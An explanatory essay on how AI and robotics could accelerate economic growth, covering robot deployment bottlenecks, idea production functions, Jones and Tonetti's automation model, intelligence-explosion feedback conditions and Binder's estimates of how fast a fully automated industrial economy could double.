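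Roboticists have long expected physical skills to come late. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He explained this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, by arguing that evolution has refined how animals see and move over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find walking across a cluttered room easy because the difficult part happens without conscious effort.

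This explains why people misjudge the difficulty, but it doesn't show that the gap must last. Computer vision was one of Moravec's hard problems, and it is now good enough for driverless taxis. More recent explanations concern the practical difficulties of building and training robots.

The first is a lack of data on physical work. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written for other reasons, but nobody has kept a comparable record of the forces a hand applies when tightening a pipe fitting. The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) describes a "100,000-year data gap", roughly the time a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. A thousand people operating robots by remote control for 2,000 hours a year would take more than four centuries to record that many hours. The comparison is crude, because an hour of video and touch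 contains much more information than an hour of reading, though much of it is repetitive. Robots can also learn from ordinary video and simulation, but simulations handle friction and soft materials poorly, and video doesn't show how hard a plumber is pushing.

Robots also practise more slowly than software. A coding model can attempt thousands of problems at once and have a computer mark them all. A robot learning to load a dishwasher practises in real time, and someone or something has to judge each result and put the dishes back. Each attempt also wears out motors and gears, and a bad one may break the robot or whatever it is holding.

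Wear is less of an obstacle to using robots than to training them. A robot that costs $30,000 and lasts only 5,000 hours has a hardware cost of $6 an hour. A car driven 150,000 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour runs for about as long. If the robot works at a third of human speed, its hardware costs $18 for each hour of human work it replaces. That leaves out repairs, electricity and computing, but it is still well below what many employers pay for an hour of work.

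Robots pose a safety problem that office software doesn't, because a machine strong enough to lift a person can also injure one. Many factories put their robots behind fences, but that wouldn't work for a robot that lifts patients in a hospital ward.

Finally, owners replace equipment slowly. Factories installed over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and the number in use rose by about 410,000, so they retired about 190,000, or 4% of the stock. Most of the robots in use in five years will therefore be ones that factories already own. Better software can improve some of them, but many lack the cameras and sensors it would need.

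### Would general AI soon bring capable robots?

Damon Binder, who wrote the AI Frontiers essay on an industrial explosion, thinks most of this gap would close soon after AI could do all cognitive work. He points out that remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, so an AI that had mastered all remote jobs would have the skills to operate a machine.

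He then argues that the machines are good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. Machines did much more when a person controlled them. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used similar machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Employers used remote control only where a worker could not be present, because they still had to pay an operator. If AI replaced the operator, the same hardware would be worth using almost anywhere.

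People who operate robots remotely work entirely through information, so their work counts as cognitive under the usual definition. AI that could do all cognitive work could therefore do whatever a human operator can do through a robot. The open question is how much people can do through today's robots, and researchers can investigate that without waiting for better AI.

Binder also thinks cost is a minor issue. The G1, a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, costs roughly $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to bring the price of a full-sized model down to $20,000. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock at human speed, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. At a third of human speed and 16 hours a day, it would still take only about six months.

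The evidence mostly supports his diagnosis that control is the scarce part. Waymo's cars entered a closed freeway because they misjudged the situation, not because their brakes or steering failed, and a person watching through the same cameras would probably have stopped. Humanoid makers can evidently build bodies by the tens of thousands, but putting them to useful work is still at an early stage.

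Hands are the weakest part of the case. A surgeon working through a machine has specialised instruments, a prepared patient and staff in the room, but a plumber reaching behind a boiler relies on touch. Rodney Brooks's doubts about robots without a comparable sense of touch apply whether a human or an AI controls the robot. Most humanoids are also too new to have shown whether they can withstand long hours of rough work. AI engineers would help design better hardware, which could solve both problems, but testing a new hand still takes months of use.

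Binder's argument also depends on AI being able to do every remote job, and he says current systems are not close to this. His own attempts to automate his job have failed. AI is advancing fastest in software and mathematics, which don't require real-time control. It could take over most cognitive work, measured by wages, some years before it could control a robot hand as well as a person does. During those years physical work would be a bottleneck, and Binder's argument would not yet apply.

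### From a working robot to a large fleet

A capable robot adds almost nothing to GDP while it remains in a laboratory, and deploying it widely can take years. By June 2026, six years after opening its service to the public, Waymo had covered 270 million driverless miles, about as many as Americans drive in 45 minutes. Better AI could shorten the part of the delay that came from caution and from improving the software, but Waymo also had to buy cars, fit them with sensors, build depots and get permission city by city.

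A rough calculation can indicate how long it would take to build a large enough fleet of general-purpose robots. If 30% of American workers do physical jobs, the lowest of the earlier estimates, that is about 48 million people. Where robots can work day and night, each could cover about four 40-hour weeks, so 12 million might be enough if they worked as fast as people. Suppose makers ship 50,000 humanoids in the first year, all of them go to the United States and none wear out.

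| Growth in yearly shipments | Years to ship 12 million | Years to ship 48 million |
|---|---|---|
| Double every year | 8 | 10 |
| Quadruple every year | 5 | 6 |

Quadrupling is close to the recent pace, but few industries have kept that up for five years, and other countries would want robots too. But a robot that could do most physical jobs would attract far more investment than today's robots do, and specialised non-humanoid machines could also do much of the work. In Binder's own model, robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years of general AI, partly because robots help to build the factories.

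Binder calls such delays a "rounding error" next to the uncertainty about whether general AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is fair if the question is whether explosive growth ever happens, but a delay of five or ten years would largely determine a forecast for the decade after cognitive work becomes cheap.

Regulation could delay physical automation more for some kinds of work than for others. Binder expects that if one American state keeps robots out, the build-out will move to a neighboring state. This is plausible for factories, which can ship their products anywhere. But taxi rides, nursing and house repairs have to happen where the customers are, so a local ban would leave that work to people for as long as it lasted.

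## Automated research and the path to faster growth

If robots took over a tenth of all jobs, a country would become richer, but growth would return to its old rate once all the robots were at work. This one-time gain is a level effect. It becomes a growth effect, a lasting rise in the growth rate, when the extra output funds more of whatever raised it and each round of this feedback adds at least as much as the last. Both machines and research can create this feedback, because a richer economy can build more machines and fund more research.

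### Why research gets harder

Growth economists describe research with an idea production function, an equation that links research effort to the rate at which technology improves. The usual form is

dA/dt = q · R^λ · A^φ,

where A is the stock of ideas, R is research effort and q is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if research teams duplicate each other's work, so that doubling the effort less than doubles the flow of new ideas. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make the next ones easier, and negative if people have already made the easy discoveries. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

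g_A = q · R^λ / A^(1−φ).

If φ is below 1, this rate falls as ideas accumulate unless research effort keeps rising. Jones and Tonetti set λ = 1 and φ = −2, based on earlier work by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. With these values, each doubling of A means that eight times as much research is needed to keep A growing at the same rate, so effort has to grow by 3% a year for ideas to grow by 1%. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions computer hardware, agriculture and drug development as fields that have needed far more research labour to sustain the same pace of progress.

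Suppose AI makes research effort ten times as large overnight, and effort then goes back to growing by 3% a year. With these exponents, the growth rate of ideas jumps from 1% to 10%, then falls to 3% after ten years and 2% after twenty. Technology ends up 2.2 times as advanced as it would have been, which is a large gain but still a level effect. To raise growth permanently, the supply of automated researchers has to keep growing faster than the supply of human researchers did.

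### When machines replace all labour

In Zeira's model, output is proportional to K^α · L^(1−α), with α around one-third today. Doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same therefore raises output by only 26%. If machines can do every task, α becomes 1 and the equation reduces to

Y = B · K,

where B is output per unit of capital. Doubling the machines now doubles output, because there is no fixed workforce to share them. If people invest a fraction i of output and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year, capital grows at the rate i · B − δ.

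Jones and Tonetti assume a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output (so B = 0.4), investment of 20% of output and depreciation of 5% a year. A fully automated economy would then grow by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, which is about the present growth rate of total output. Investing 40% would raise growth to 11%, and investing 60% would raise it to 19%. To grow very fast, a fully automated economy would therefore also have to invest much more or get more output from each machine, and there are physical limits on how quickly it can build machines.

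Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, call faster growth a robust result of fully automating production, even if research stays as it is. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, find that growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. But if automation is nearly complete, they think explosive growth this century is only about as likely as not.

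Models of this kind produce constant growth only if the exponent on capital is exactly 1. If some fixed factor such as land keeps even a small share of income, the exponent is below 1 and growth fades. This is an old objection to the models, but the fading can be extremely slow. With an exponent of 0.95, the growth rate of capital before depreciation falls by only 29% while the capital stock grows a thousandfold. With 0.9 it halves, and with two-thirds it falls by 90%. Someone forecasting the next few decades can safely ignore the difference between 1 and 0.95.

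The objection is weaker still when research grows with the economy. Suppose that 1% more ideas raises output by 1%, and that research spending is a constant fraction of output. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, a 1% rise in output eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of 1%. Growth accelerates without limit if the exponent on capital is above two-thirds, since that exponent plus one-third is then more than 1. Today's exponent is about one-third, which fits the absence of explosive growth so far.

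This calculation assumes that the exponent on capital rises steadily as machines take over more tasks, which is true at σ = 1. But when tasks are complements, capital's share can stay almost the same through decades of automation, as it did in the United States after 1950. Determining whether and when the threshold is crossed therefore requires a model with weak links.

### Three possibilities for the last tasks

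Jones and Tonetti built such a model by adding an idea production function to their task model. Ideas raise the productivity of machines and, much more slowly, of people. Research uses a constant share of total output, so automating ordinary production automates research to the same degree. Jones and Tonetti rank tasks by how well machines can do them relative to people, and the long-run outcome depends on the tasks ranked last.

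If machines can never do some of the tasks, growth first speeds up and then slows down. The economy ends up growing only as fast as people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5% a year for that rate "via introspection". Their examples of work that people will probably do for at least several decades are rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal, playing professional sport, and helping an elderly person with dementia through a confused night.

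If machines have some ability at every task, rising wages eventually make them the cheaper choice everywhere, and people drop out of production after a finite time. Output then follows Y = B · K, with B rising as machines improve, and growth explodes.

In an intermediate case, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Capital's share of income settles at about 36%, so weak links never disappear. Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly output feeds into ideas and ideas feed back into output.

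### Measuring the feedback

Jones and Tonetti call the strength of this feedback Φ (not to be confused with the exponent φ). It is easiest to understand by following an extra 1% of output. Research spending rises by 1%, which eventually raises the stock of ideas by λ/(1−φ) per cent. The new ideas improve people and machines, and a richer economy also builds more machines. Altogether output per person rises by a further Φ per cent, where

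Φ = λ/(1−φ) × [θ_h + s/(1−s) × θ_m].

A 1% increase in ideas raises the productivity of people by θ_h percent and of machines by θ_m percent, and s is capital's long-run share of income. Dividing by 1 − s accounts for the additional machines.

If Φ is below 1, each round of feedback is smaller than the last and growth settles at a constant rate. Output per person then grows in the long run at

g = Φn/(1−Φ),

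where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, each round is larger than the last and growth explodes even with a constant population. Only constant growth without population growth needs the exact value Φ = 1, so the knife-edge objection doesn't apply to explosive growth here.

Jones and Tonetti calculate Φ for two futures. In the first, automation continues as it has in American private business since 1950. They set θ_h = 0.5 and θ_m = 4.13, which gives Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) = 0.95. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, which raises θ_m to 9.96 and Φ to 2.06.

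A Φ of 0.95 is close to the threshold of 1, above which growth would explode. With population growth of 1% a year, it implies long-run growth of 19% a year, while a Φ of 0.90 implies 9%. If the population grew by only 0.2% a year, long-run growth at Φ = 0.95 would be 3.8%.

Jones and Tonetti also link Φ directly to the historical data:

Φ ≈ (growth of human productivity + x/(1−σ)) / growth of total output,

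where x is the automation rate. For private business this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. If ChatGPT's count of automated tasks gave an automation rate twice too high, Φ would be about 0.6 and long-run growth little more than 1% a year, assuming people still improve by 0.5%. The historical data therefore can't tell us on which side of the threshold the economy lies.

### Two simulations

The simulations start in 2020. The table shows the intermediate case, in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero.

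| | Automation continues as before | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
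| Long run | 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |

If automation continues as before, growth eventually rises from 2% to 19%, but so slowly that hardly anyone alive today would notice. All three assumptions about the last tasks produce almost identical paths for the next 75 years, so observing growth over that period would not reveal whether some tasks will always need people.

In the model, if all machines improve like computers, income becomes infinite in finite time unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must break down before then. A simpler equation with the same feedback puts this singularity 1/((Φ−1) × initial growth) years away, or 23 years for these values. Jones and Tonetti's full simulation takes nearly 40 years, and they attribute the delay to weak links. In his May slides, Jones says growth could explode, "but slowly".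 He compares it to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the American defence agency DARPA held a race for them in 2005.

The dates in the faster simulation are probably too early even on its own assumptions. It puts annual income growth at 4.2% in 2020 and 6.1% in 2030, but actual growth is still around 2%. If machines in general began to improve like computers in 2027, growth would reach nearly 10% around 2047, and the singularity would come in the mid-2060s.

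The figures are also sensitive to small revisions. Jones's May slides put growth in 2040 at 13.0% instead of 9.6%, and income at 3.2 times the old trend instead of 2.4. The slower simulation hardly changed. Jones and Tonetti issued a further version in November 2026, so none of these numbers is final.

### Replies from people who expect faster growth

Coey wrote his reply on 11 March 2026, when the latest version of Jones and Tonetti's paper was the January draft, in which output was only 4% above its old trend by 2040. The 29 March version includes the simulation based on computers, which addresses part of his criticism. His remaining objections concern the model's structure.

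AI may change the idea production function itself. Scientists with AI could find and combine earlier work more easily, which would raise φ, and could choose their experiments better, which would raise λ. Jones and Tonetti already set λ to 1, so it has little room to rise. A higher φ would matter more. Raising it from −2 to −1 increases Φ in the slower simulation from 0.95 to 1.43, which is enough for an eventual explosion, but with growth starting at 2%, the simple formula puts that explosion 116 years away. Raising φ to 0, so that past discoveries no longer make new ones harder, would shorten the wait to 27 years, though weak links would lengthen it again. AI would therefore have to remove most of the historical decline in research productivity to change the forecast for the next few decades. Coey admits that the evidence for such a change is still anecdotal.

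He also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that companies can accumulate quickly. This would greatly speed up the automation of cognitive tasks, but it would not by itself remove the physical weak links. Digital workers would raise output towards the ceiling that earlier sections calculated for free cognitive work. They could raise the ceiling itself only by doing research, for example on better robots.

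Some people who expect growth of at least 30% by 2040 accept most of the model but dispute its timing. They think general-purpose robots will match human workers by about 2030. They argue that AI crossed a threshold when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 can't show the effects. They attribute the long tail of tasks that are slow to automate to older machines, each of which could do only one job.

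The Y = B · K model can be used to test whether these beliefs imply 30% growth by 2040. Suppose machines take over every task in 2030, with B at 0.4, investment at 20% of output and depreciation at 5%. If machines then improve by 4% a year, as in the slower simulation, growth reaches about 11% in 2040. If they improve by 10% a year, as in the computer industry, growth reaches 27%, and investing a quarter of output would raise that to 32%. So 30% growth by 2040 follows from these beliefs, but it requires both robots that can do any job and machines of every kind that improve as fast as computers. Having such robots by 2030 already looks optimistic, given how slowly the number of working robots is growing.

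The disagreement is therefore mostly about the speed of automation. Both sides expect growth to accelerate once machines can do nearly everything. In their slower simulation, Jones and Tonetti infer when this will happen from seventy years of data, while their critics rely on the last five years.

### Bottlenecks inside research

Jones and Tonetti treat research as if it used the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy. But much research is cognitive work, so AI might automate it sooner than other work. In *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones writes that AI's effect on research and development is arguably its most important economic effect, because new ideas drive living standards. His 2025 paper *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, however, suggests that bottlenecks may limit the effect on growth even when AI automates research. The paper uses the cost shares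 of research tasks to study these bottlenecks.

The table applies the earlier formulas for free tasks to a research budget. It gives the factor by which research output rises when AI makes part of the work free. The lower number in each cell applies if the remaining work gets no more people or equipment. The higher number applies if laboratories move everything they save to the remaining work and use it equally well there.

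| Share of research costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 to 2.7 times | 2 to 4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 to 27 times | 10 to 100 times |

These are increases in the flow of research, and diminishing returns reduce their effect on technology. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, a hundredfold increase in research eventually makes the stock of ideas 4.6 times as large as it would otherwise have been.

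Fields differ widely in how much of their work AI can take over. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) describes scenarios in which AI does the non-physical part of research, doubling scientific output in some fields and raising it 15-fold in computer science and statistics. If automating a share s of the work multiplies output by 1/(1−s), a doubling means that half of the work is physical, and a 15-fold rise means that only about 7% is. Mathematics and software would then advance much faster than fields such as materials science and medicine, where researchers have to make things and wait for results.

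In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse likewise separate the cognitive inputs to research from physical ones such as experiments. They think AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress within a few years. The idea production function gives a rough estimate of the research this would take. A century of 1% growth makes the stock of ideas 2.7 times as large. Fitting that into a decade requires growth of 10% a year. By the end of the decade, each percentage point of growth would take 20 times as much research as it does today, so research effort would have to be about 200 times its present level.

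If half of research costs are physical and σ is 0.5, unlimited cognitive work raises research output only two- to fourfold. A 200-fold increase would take a σ close to 1, a physical share of a few per cent, or an enormous expansion of laboratories and test equipment. AI could also reduce the need for experiments by designing better ones or by simulating them, which would raise σ. This seems promising where people understand the underlying physics well, but less so in medicine, where a trial of a drug meant to extend life by five years can't finish in one year.

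When AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck should move to later stages, such as testing and checking. If scientists using AI think of hypotheses faster than anyone can test them, the backlog will grow.

A growing backlog of untested hypotheses would not prove that the limit is lasting, because some of the testing is cognitive work that better AI could do. A longer list of hypotheses may also help if AI makes it easier to choose the most promising ones. Much depends on whether each test is delayed by a shortage of analysts, technicians or machines, or by the time it takes to run.

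### Can AI research accelerate by itself?

Research on AI software is the most likely exception to these limits, since it needs no wet labs and AI companies already use AI for it. AI systems that are better at research improve AI further, and the improved systems then do more research. This feedback loop could cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities improve faster and faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but judges that the loop could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

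*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three terms:

return to R&D × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of capabilities to better algorithms > 1.

The return to R&D is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. The response of research effort is the percentage by which effective effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable. This response is small if people or computing power are still the main limits on research. The last term is needed because making algorithms 1% more efficient doesn't necessarily make AI 1% more capable.

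A bottleneck slows progress by lowering the middle term. Suppose that the return to R&D is 2, that capabilities rise in step with algorithms, and that AI accounts for 80% of the cost of research. In a competitive market the middle term equals that cost share, so the product is 1.6 and progress accelerates. With σ = 0.5, a fourfold rise in AI work relative to other inputs reduces AI's share to 50% and the product to 1. Beyond that point progress slows unless AI takes over more of the remaining tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise concludes that lagging tasks account for a growing share of the effective cost of research and eventually determine the pace of progress.

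That paper also explains why AI must become more efficient as well as more capable. More capable AI can do more kinds of research task, while more efficient AI lets the same computers run more automated researchers. Without gains in efficiency, the number of automated researchers is fixed, and the idea production function implies that a fixed number can't sustain exponential growth.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete model of these loops. Coey had criticized Jones and Tonetti for not distinguishing ideas about AI from other ideas. This model separates research into a network of sectors, in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Better software can speed up chip design, for example, and better chips can speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research, which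 creates an economic loop. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simulation, which they describe as simple, to trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough, though the result depends heavily on that condition. Jones and Tonetti also get an explosion once automation is fast enough. The two papers' timelines differ by decades, mainly because Davidson and colleagues extrapolate recent AI progress while Jones and Tonetti extrapolate the history of machines.

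Physical equipment also sets limits that these equations leave out. In the standard model, diminishing returns are the same at every scale, so they can slow progress but never stop it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds two limits. First, a new generation of AI takes some minimum time to build, even if machines do all the work, so the growth rate has a maximum set by the speed of machines. Some steps in AI research are already very short, but they make up a tiny part of the process, and speeding them up further would soon stop helping. Second, the level AI can reach has an upper limit. On this account, an intelligence explosion begins at the pace of human research, accelerates as machines take over, settles at a much faster constant growth rate and finally levels off.

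*Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, by the research organisation Forethought, puts the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating AI progress at roughly 50%. The chance is about 65% for better chip technology alone and about 80% for producing more chips alone. The software feedback loop has the lowest odds but could start soonest, because it needs no new factories. The chip production loop faces weaker diminishing returns, since a second factory works about as well as the first, but its speed is limited by how fast people or robots can build factories.

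Even a successful software loop would not necessarily raise GDP growth for long, because physical work could still cap output, as in Kording and Marinescu's model. An intelligence explosion would raise long-run growth mainly by producing technologies that lift this cap, such as more dexterous robots and cheaper ways to build power plants. AI might design those technologies within months, but engineers would still have to test the designs, and people or machines would have to build them.

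## How fast machines could build more machines

If machines did the building as well as the designing, the economy could grow without more workers, but it would still need more machines. A robot factory needs motors and steel, a steelworks needs furnaces and electricity, and a power station needs turbines and concrete. All of these are produced with other equipment, so the economy can grow no faster than this entire stock of equipment can reproduce itself.

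### The Von Neumann growth rate

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy's stock of machines and structures can reproduce itself if people reinvest all output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it.

A hypothetical economy makes only steel and machines. Each machine in a steelworks produces 10 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in a machine works uses 10 tonnes of steel a year to build one new machine. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. With 100 machines, the economy grows fastest if 50 are in each sector. The steelworks then produce 500 tonnes, exactly enough for 50 new machines. Ten of these replace worn-out ones, so the stock grows by 40.

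There is a quicker way to get the same answer. Each new machine takes up one machine for a year in the machine works and another for a year in the steelworks, which makes two machine-years. The growth rate is therefore

g = 1/(1 + 1) − 0.1 = 0.4, or 40% a year.

If the machine works became infinitely productive, the first 1 in the brackets would fall to zero and growth would rise to 90%. Steel is now the bottleneck, but it limits how fast output grows, not how large output can get, because this economy, which could not build more workers, can always build more steelworks.

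The mix of equipment matters too. If 80 of the 100 machines were in the machine works and nobody could move them, there would be steel for only 20 new machines, and growth would start at 10%. The economy would have to build steelworks before it could grow at full speed.

With hundreds of sectors, the same reasoning gives the equation

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x is the list of every sector's output. Ax is what the sectors use up in production, Dx is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and Bx is the equipment they must have in place. The Von Neumann growth rate is the value of g that satisfies the equation with every sector's output above zero.

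### An estimate from American industry

Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) solves this equation for the United States. The government's input-output tables show what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, and companion tables show what equipment each sector owns and how fast it wears out. The latest detailed tables are for 2017. The method has worked well for ordinary growth. According to AI Frontiers, its inventor Wassily Leontief used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 and was off by a couple of percentage points.

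Binder assumes that machines can do all the work but that production methods stay as they were in 2017. A robot body costs $30,000. A server with eight AI chips, including its share of the building and cooling, costs $425,000 and replaces over a hundred workers. The number of workers replaced depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude.

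The result also depends on how many hours a week equipment runs. "Emergency" utilisation means every plant runs around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance.

| Use of equipment | Growth if labour is free | With robots and computing | If these cost ten times as much | Doubling time (central costs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 15 months |
| Full capacity on existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 12 months |
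| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 10.5 months |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 6.6 months |

These rates are continuously compounded, so growth of 0.79 a year multiplies output by e^0.79, or about 2.2, each year. Binder thinks a robot economy would fall between the last two rows.

Robots and computers hardly slow this economy's growth. They make up about 2% of its output, while construction's share rises from 5% to 20% and machinery's from 1% to 17%. Most of the time is spent making buildings, machine tools and metal.

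The fully automated economy in Jones and Tonetti's example grew by only 3% a year. This is lower than Binder's estimate mostly because Jones and Tonetti assumed that people invest 20% of output. If people invested all of it, the same equation would give 0.4 − 0.05, or 35% a year. The rest of the gap is probably because Binder leaves out houses, shops and other capital that makes no machines, and assumes that the equipment runs for longer.

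Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP. If machine-made goods became extremely cheap, they would make up only a small share of GDP at current prices, for the same reasons as in Baumol's model. Steel and electricity production could therefore double every year while measured GDP grew much more slowly.

### Why a six-week payback is not a six-week doubling

The $30,000 robot produces about $260,000 of value a year, at $30 an hour for 8,760 hours, so it pays for itself in six weeks. An owner who kept spending the proceeds on more robots at the same prices would double the fleet about every four weeks, but the economy that the robot is part of takes ten and a half months to double.

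One reason is that labour costs $30 an hour while workers are scarce, and a large fleet of robots would push that price down. In an economy growing at its Von Neumann rate, the return on every kind of capital equals the growth rate. At a growth rate of 0.79 a year, a $30,000 robot earns $23,700 a year, or $2.70 an hour, after wear and running costs, and pays for itself in 15 months.

The other reason is that the robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) illustrates this with a robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people earning $40,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But a robot maker might spread the cost of a factory over ten years. If the number of robots is to double in one year, their makers need new factories and must recover the cost within about a year, so this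 part of the price rises tenfold. Building factories in weeks instead of years would also be very expensive, if it were possible at all.

With these corrections the doubling time becomes one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten it to about a year, because AI would do the cognitive work that robot makers now pay people for. A second method uses the value that American manufacturing produces each year, which is about half the value of its physical capital and implies a doubling time of two years. They expect longer operating hours and better management to cut this to a year or less.

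Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting the second method, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than it seems. They also conclude, more cautiously, that the number of robots would at first take a few years to double.

### Delays and consumption

The steel in a half-built factory produces nothing. In an economy that doubles in under a year, tying it up for long is very costly. For a single sector that would grow at rate k if new equipment worked immediately, a delay of τ years reduces growth to the value of g that solves

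g = k · e^(−gτ).

With k at 0.79 and a delay of one year, growth is 0.49. Doubling k to 1.58 raises growth only to 0.75, so delays reduce growth more in economies that could otherwise grow faster.

Binder applies separate delays to structures and equipment. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so the average delay is about half the building time. Most factories take one to two years to build, so their average delay is six months to a year. If equipment takes another three months to start working, the central rate of 0.79 falls to between 0.57 and 0.63. With delays of two years for structures and six months for equipment, the rate falls to 0.46. Binder's own combined estimate, which includes costlier ore and fuel, is 0.59, a doubling in 14 months.

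All of these rates assume that people consume none of the output. Binder relaxes this with a standard model of saving, in which the best growth rate is

(G − ρ)/η,

where G is the Von Neumann rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. With ρ at about 0.1 and η at about 1.5, a ceiling of 0.59 becomes growth of 0.32 a year, and the economy doubles in just over two years.

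He suspects that competition would push investment higher. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have twice the output of the second after two years. This argument is strong for rival states in an arms race but weaker for households, who have less reason to save if they expect to be far richer in a few years.

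### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

The United States today resembles the example with too few steelworks. It has plenty of houses, shops and hospitals, but little capacity for making machinery and metal. Binder therefore modelled the fastest possible transition that never lets consumption fall below its present level, using a simplified 71-sector version of the tables. In the model, machinery and metals double within months. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow the slowest of the essential sectors because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder treats them as probably the best single measure of the size of the economy, because producing anything requires energy.

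| Utilities output compared with today | Years, with equipment used as today | Years, at emergency utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These figures leave out construction delays. With a half-year delay and half of GDP invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even at emergency utilisation, and the second takes another 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30% of GDP invested, the first doubling takes almost seven years. Binder considers four to five years most plausible for the first doubling, which means average growth of 15–19% a year. Growth in the first years of an industrial explosion would therefore be much slower than the figure of 0.79 a year implies.

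The transition can start in a small part of the economy. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of GDP into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The sector matches the rest of the economy after about five years if they put in 13%, and after about twelve if they put in 0.1%. The amount of early investment matters so little because exponential growth soon outweighs it. This result depends on the automated sector being able to make or buy everything it needs from the beginning.

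Firms chose their 2017 methods when labour was expensive, so Binder also looks for ways to grow faster without new technology. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs, and leaving these out gives a growth rate of 0.88 a year after accounting for delays. He then assumes that badly run plants catch up with well-run ones, replaces durable equipment with cheaper kinds that wear out sooner, and uses more robots in place of specialised machinery. Together, the four changes raise the rate to about 1.3 to 1.4 a year.

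Older production methods also raise the rate. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but used less capital per tonne, which is an advantage once labour is cheap. When Binder's model uses the best methods from five different years between 1947 and 2017 and includes most of the other changes, the rate reaches 1.7 to 1.8.

His central range for the faster cases is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The evidence is weaker towards the top of that range. An automated factory clearly doesn't need a canteen, but the limits on how cheaply engineers could build short-lived equipment are estimates by the AI model Claude that aren't based on measurements. The faster cases also assume that construction is as fast as the fastest on record and that permits take no time.

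### People directed by AI, then robots

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical output to start growing rapidly before robots are ready. In their first stage, AI plans the work and gives people real-time advice through phones or other sensors. The tenfold rise in output mentioned earlier would occur in this stage, and *The industrial explosion* suggests it could happen within a few years.

Their evidence is that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and that the top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. But in Binder's figures for American manufacturing, a plant in the top tenth produces only about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he counts just a third of the spread between plants as something AI could remove. The two comparisons may measure different things, since a firm can produce three times as much per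 worker by owning more machines.

Equipment is another obstacle. In Binder's data, running every plant every hour of the week raises the growth rate by a factor of 2.3, so it can raise the output of existing equipment by at most that much. A tenfold rise in output would require several times as many machines, or far more output from each machine-hour. A doubling or tripling within a few years is easier to defend.

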